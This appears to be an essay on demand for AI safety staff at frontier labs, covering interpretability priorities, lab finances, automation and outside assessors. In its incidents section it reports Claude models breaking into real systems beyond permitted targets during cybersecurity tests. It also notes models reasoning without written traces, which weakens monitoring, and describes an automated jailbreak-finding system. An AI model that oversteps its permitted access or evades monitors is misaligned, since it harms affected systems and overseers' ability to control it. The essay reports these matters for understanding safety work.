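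A lab can also change which people it wants without changing how many it employs. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how a model works, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalize.

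Lindsey's reasons are practical. Safety staff have mostly monitored models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning, and this is getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read a model's internal activity. It also needs people to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and to explain the causes publicly.

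The implications for applicants are a matter of inference. The new work probably favors engineers who can run a monitor cheaply on a live product, and investigators who can reconstruct an incident and write it up clearly. Someone who has spent years developing new methods for reverse-engineering neural networks is probably a weaker candidate than she was in 2024, unless she can show that her methods detect real problems. Doctoral students are especially exposed because 18 months is much shorter than a PhD. A student who chose her topic to suit Anthropic in 2023 may graduate when employers want different skills.

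She can't easily take the old agenda to Google DeepMind either. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described how the interpretability team there had made a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for AGI going well. If universities have the money, they may be able to hire some of the people who preferred the older research.

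The older research could also become popular again. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and must be untangled before anyone can study them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. He found that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He calls his broader claim a working hypothesis.

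Cammarata works at Goodfire, and OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, the field wouldn't gain anyone, since Goodfire's researchers already have safety jobs. But OpenAI might then start advertising for the skills Anthropic now seems to want less.

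### Whether the labs can still afford it

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, linked the stall to the company's newest model. AI shares had already fallen sharply that autumn, and the news triggered another sell-off of technology stocks on December 4, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

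Safety salaries are tiny next to these sums. Suppose OpenAI has 200 safety staff, the highest figure anyone has reported, and each costs $1 million a year including equity. Dismissing all of them would save $200 million a year, an amount OpenAI loses in less than a day and a half. So it has little financial reason to single out safety staff for cuts. A company-wide freeze could still affect them, and other teams want their computing power, which may cost more than they do.

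A change of priorities is a bigger danger. In September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed slower development and said they would put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI also planned to delay its stock market listing (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Less than three months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was "time-discounted revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

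Discounting means valuing a dollar earned years from now less than a dollar earned today. By that standard, research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet looks like a poor use of staff, while safeguards look better because they help sell the product. OpenAI is also counting on cybersecurity products for growth, and it can hardly sell those widely without people who stop criminals from misusing them. If the memo affects safety hiring at all, my guess is that OpenAI will hire fewer theorists and about as many safeguards engineers as before.

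Anthropic is in much better financial shape. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz went through its stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The listing went ahead in November and raised another $81 billion. Anthropic could therefore keep hiring safety staff through a long downturn if it wanted to.

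But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, about six times the cash it had in October. If revenue falls short of expectations, stopping hiring may be easier than getting out of those contracts. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI. That gives managers some legal protection for spending on safety, but it doesn't require them to employ any particular number of people.

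Falling share prices also affect recruitment directly, because labs pay staff partly in equity. METR can't offer equity, so its cash salaries compare better with lab pay when lab shares are falling.

### AI that does safety work

Altman's argument for slower hiring in early 2026 also applies to safety teams. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. The method had to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounties, which pay people for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that ran between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

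Hardly any of those outsiders held a safety job at Anthropic, so the system may not have replaced any employees. But it shows that AI can take over a task that used to need many skilled people. A few people are still needed to build such a system, check its results and fix the weaknesses it finds.

Whether automation shrinks a safety team depends on how much more work the lab wants done. If AI triples what each person can do, a lab that wants twice as much safety work needs a third fewer staff, while one that wants four times as much needs a third more.

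There are good reasons to expect labs to want a lot more safety staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and proposes measuring how well people oversee those systems. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. If that plan works, the company will have far more AI activity to check, but also a strong incentive to let other AI systems do the checking.

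Junior staff are probably most at risk. Only a small share of safety vacancies were open to beginners to begin with, and AI can already run many of the experiments that new researchers once ran for senior colleagues. A lab that automates this work saves money now but trains fewer of the people it will want as senior researchers in five years.

### Incidents, outside assessors and the law

Misbehaving AI agents create safety work. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests, including a hacking exercise deliberately set up wrong so that the model can solve it only by going outside the permitted targets. Safety staff have to design such tests, run them on every new model and investigate the failures.

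Labs can get safety work done without hiring more staff. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four evaluation groups, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The three researchers fired in October had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but that has not happened. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

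Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If both programs grow, part of the labs' demand for safety work will turn into jobs at independent organizations, which already can't find enough experienced people. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include cool-off periods. If these keep assessors from taking a job at OpenAI for a while after an assessment, they would slow the movement of staff from nonprofits to the lab.

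Legal duties, such as those California's safety law places on large developers, are the steadiest source of demand because a company can't drop them in a bad quarter. But meeting the legal minimum may take far fewer people than the labs employ now. A regulator's inquiry also creates work, although much of it goes to lawyers, and the technical staff who reconstruct what a model did may have to postpone their research.

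### What job advertisements could show

Job advertisements so far show no sign of a collapse in demand. Google DeepMind was recruiting for its safety team in July 2026, and OpenAI has advertised highly paid safety posts. Anthropic was taking applications for its Residency in November, while AI shares were falling, though not all residents will work on safety. But these advertisements are too few to establish a trend, and most went up before the worst of the financial news. Some may also stay online after a lab has stopped hiring for the post.

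Dated counts of labs' safety job postings through the downturn would be much better evidence. Someone could save each lab's careers page every week, identify safety jobs by one fixed definition, and record when each posting appears and disappears. They would also need to count the lab's other technical postings in the same way. If both kinds fall by 40%, the lab has probably slowed all its hiring. If safety postings fall by 70% and the others by 10%, the lab has probably made safety hiring a lower priority, even if its executives say otherwise.

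She would need several months of data, because the numbers are small. Zurek's data contain 645 lab postings over three years, or about 18 a month. If postings arrived independently, a typical month would differ from that average by about four, so a drop to 12 could easily be chance. A drop from 54 to 36 over three months would be fairly convincing. For Anthropic alone, at about seven postings a month, detecting a drop of a third would take roughly six months. Labs also tend to post jobs in batches, which makes the counts noisier.

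She would still miss the jobs that labs fill with their own engineers. A lab that stops advertising safety jobs could keep expanding its safety teams through internal transfers, or it could block transfers too, as Meta did in 2025. She could tell which was happening only from the lab's own hiring records.
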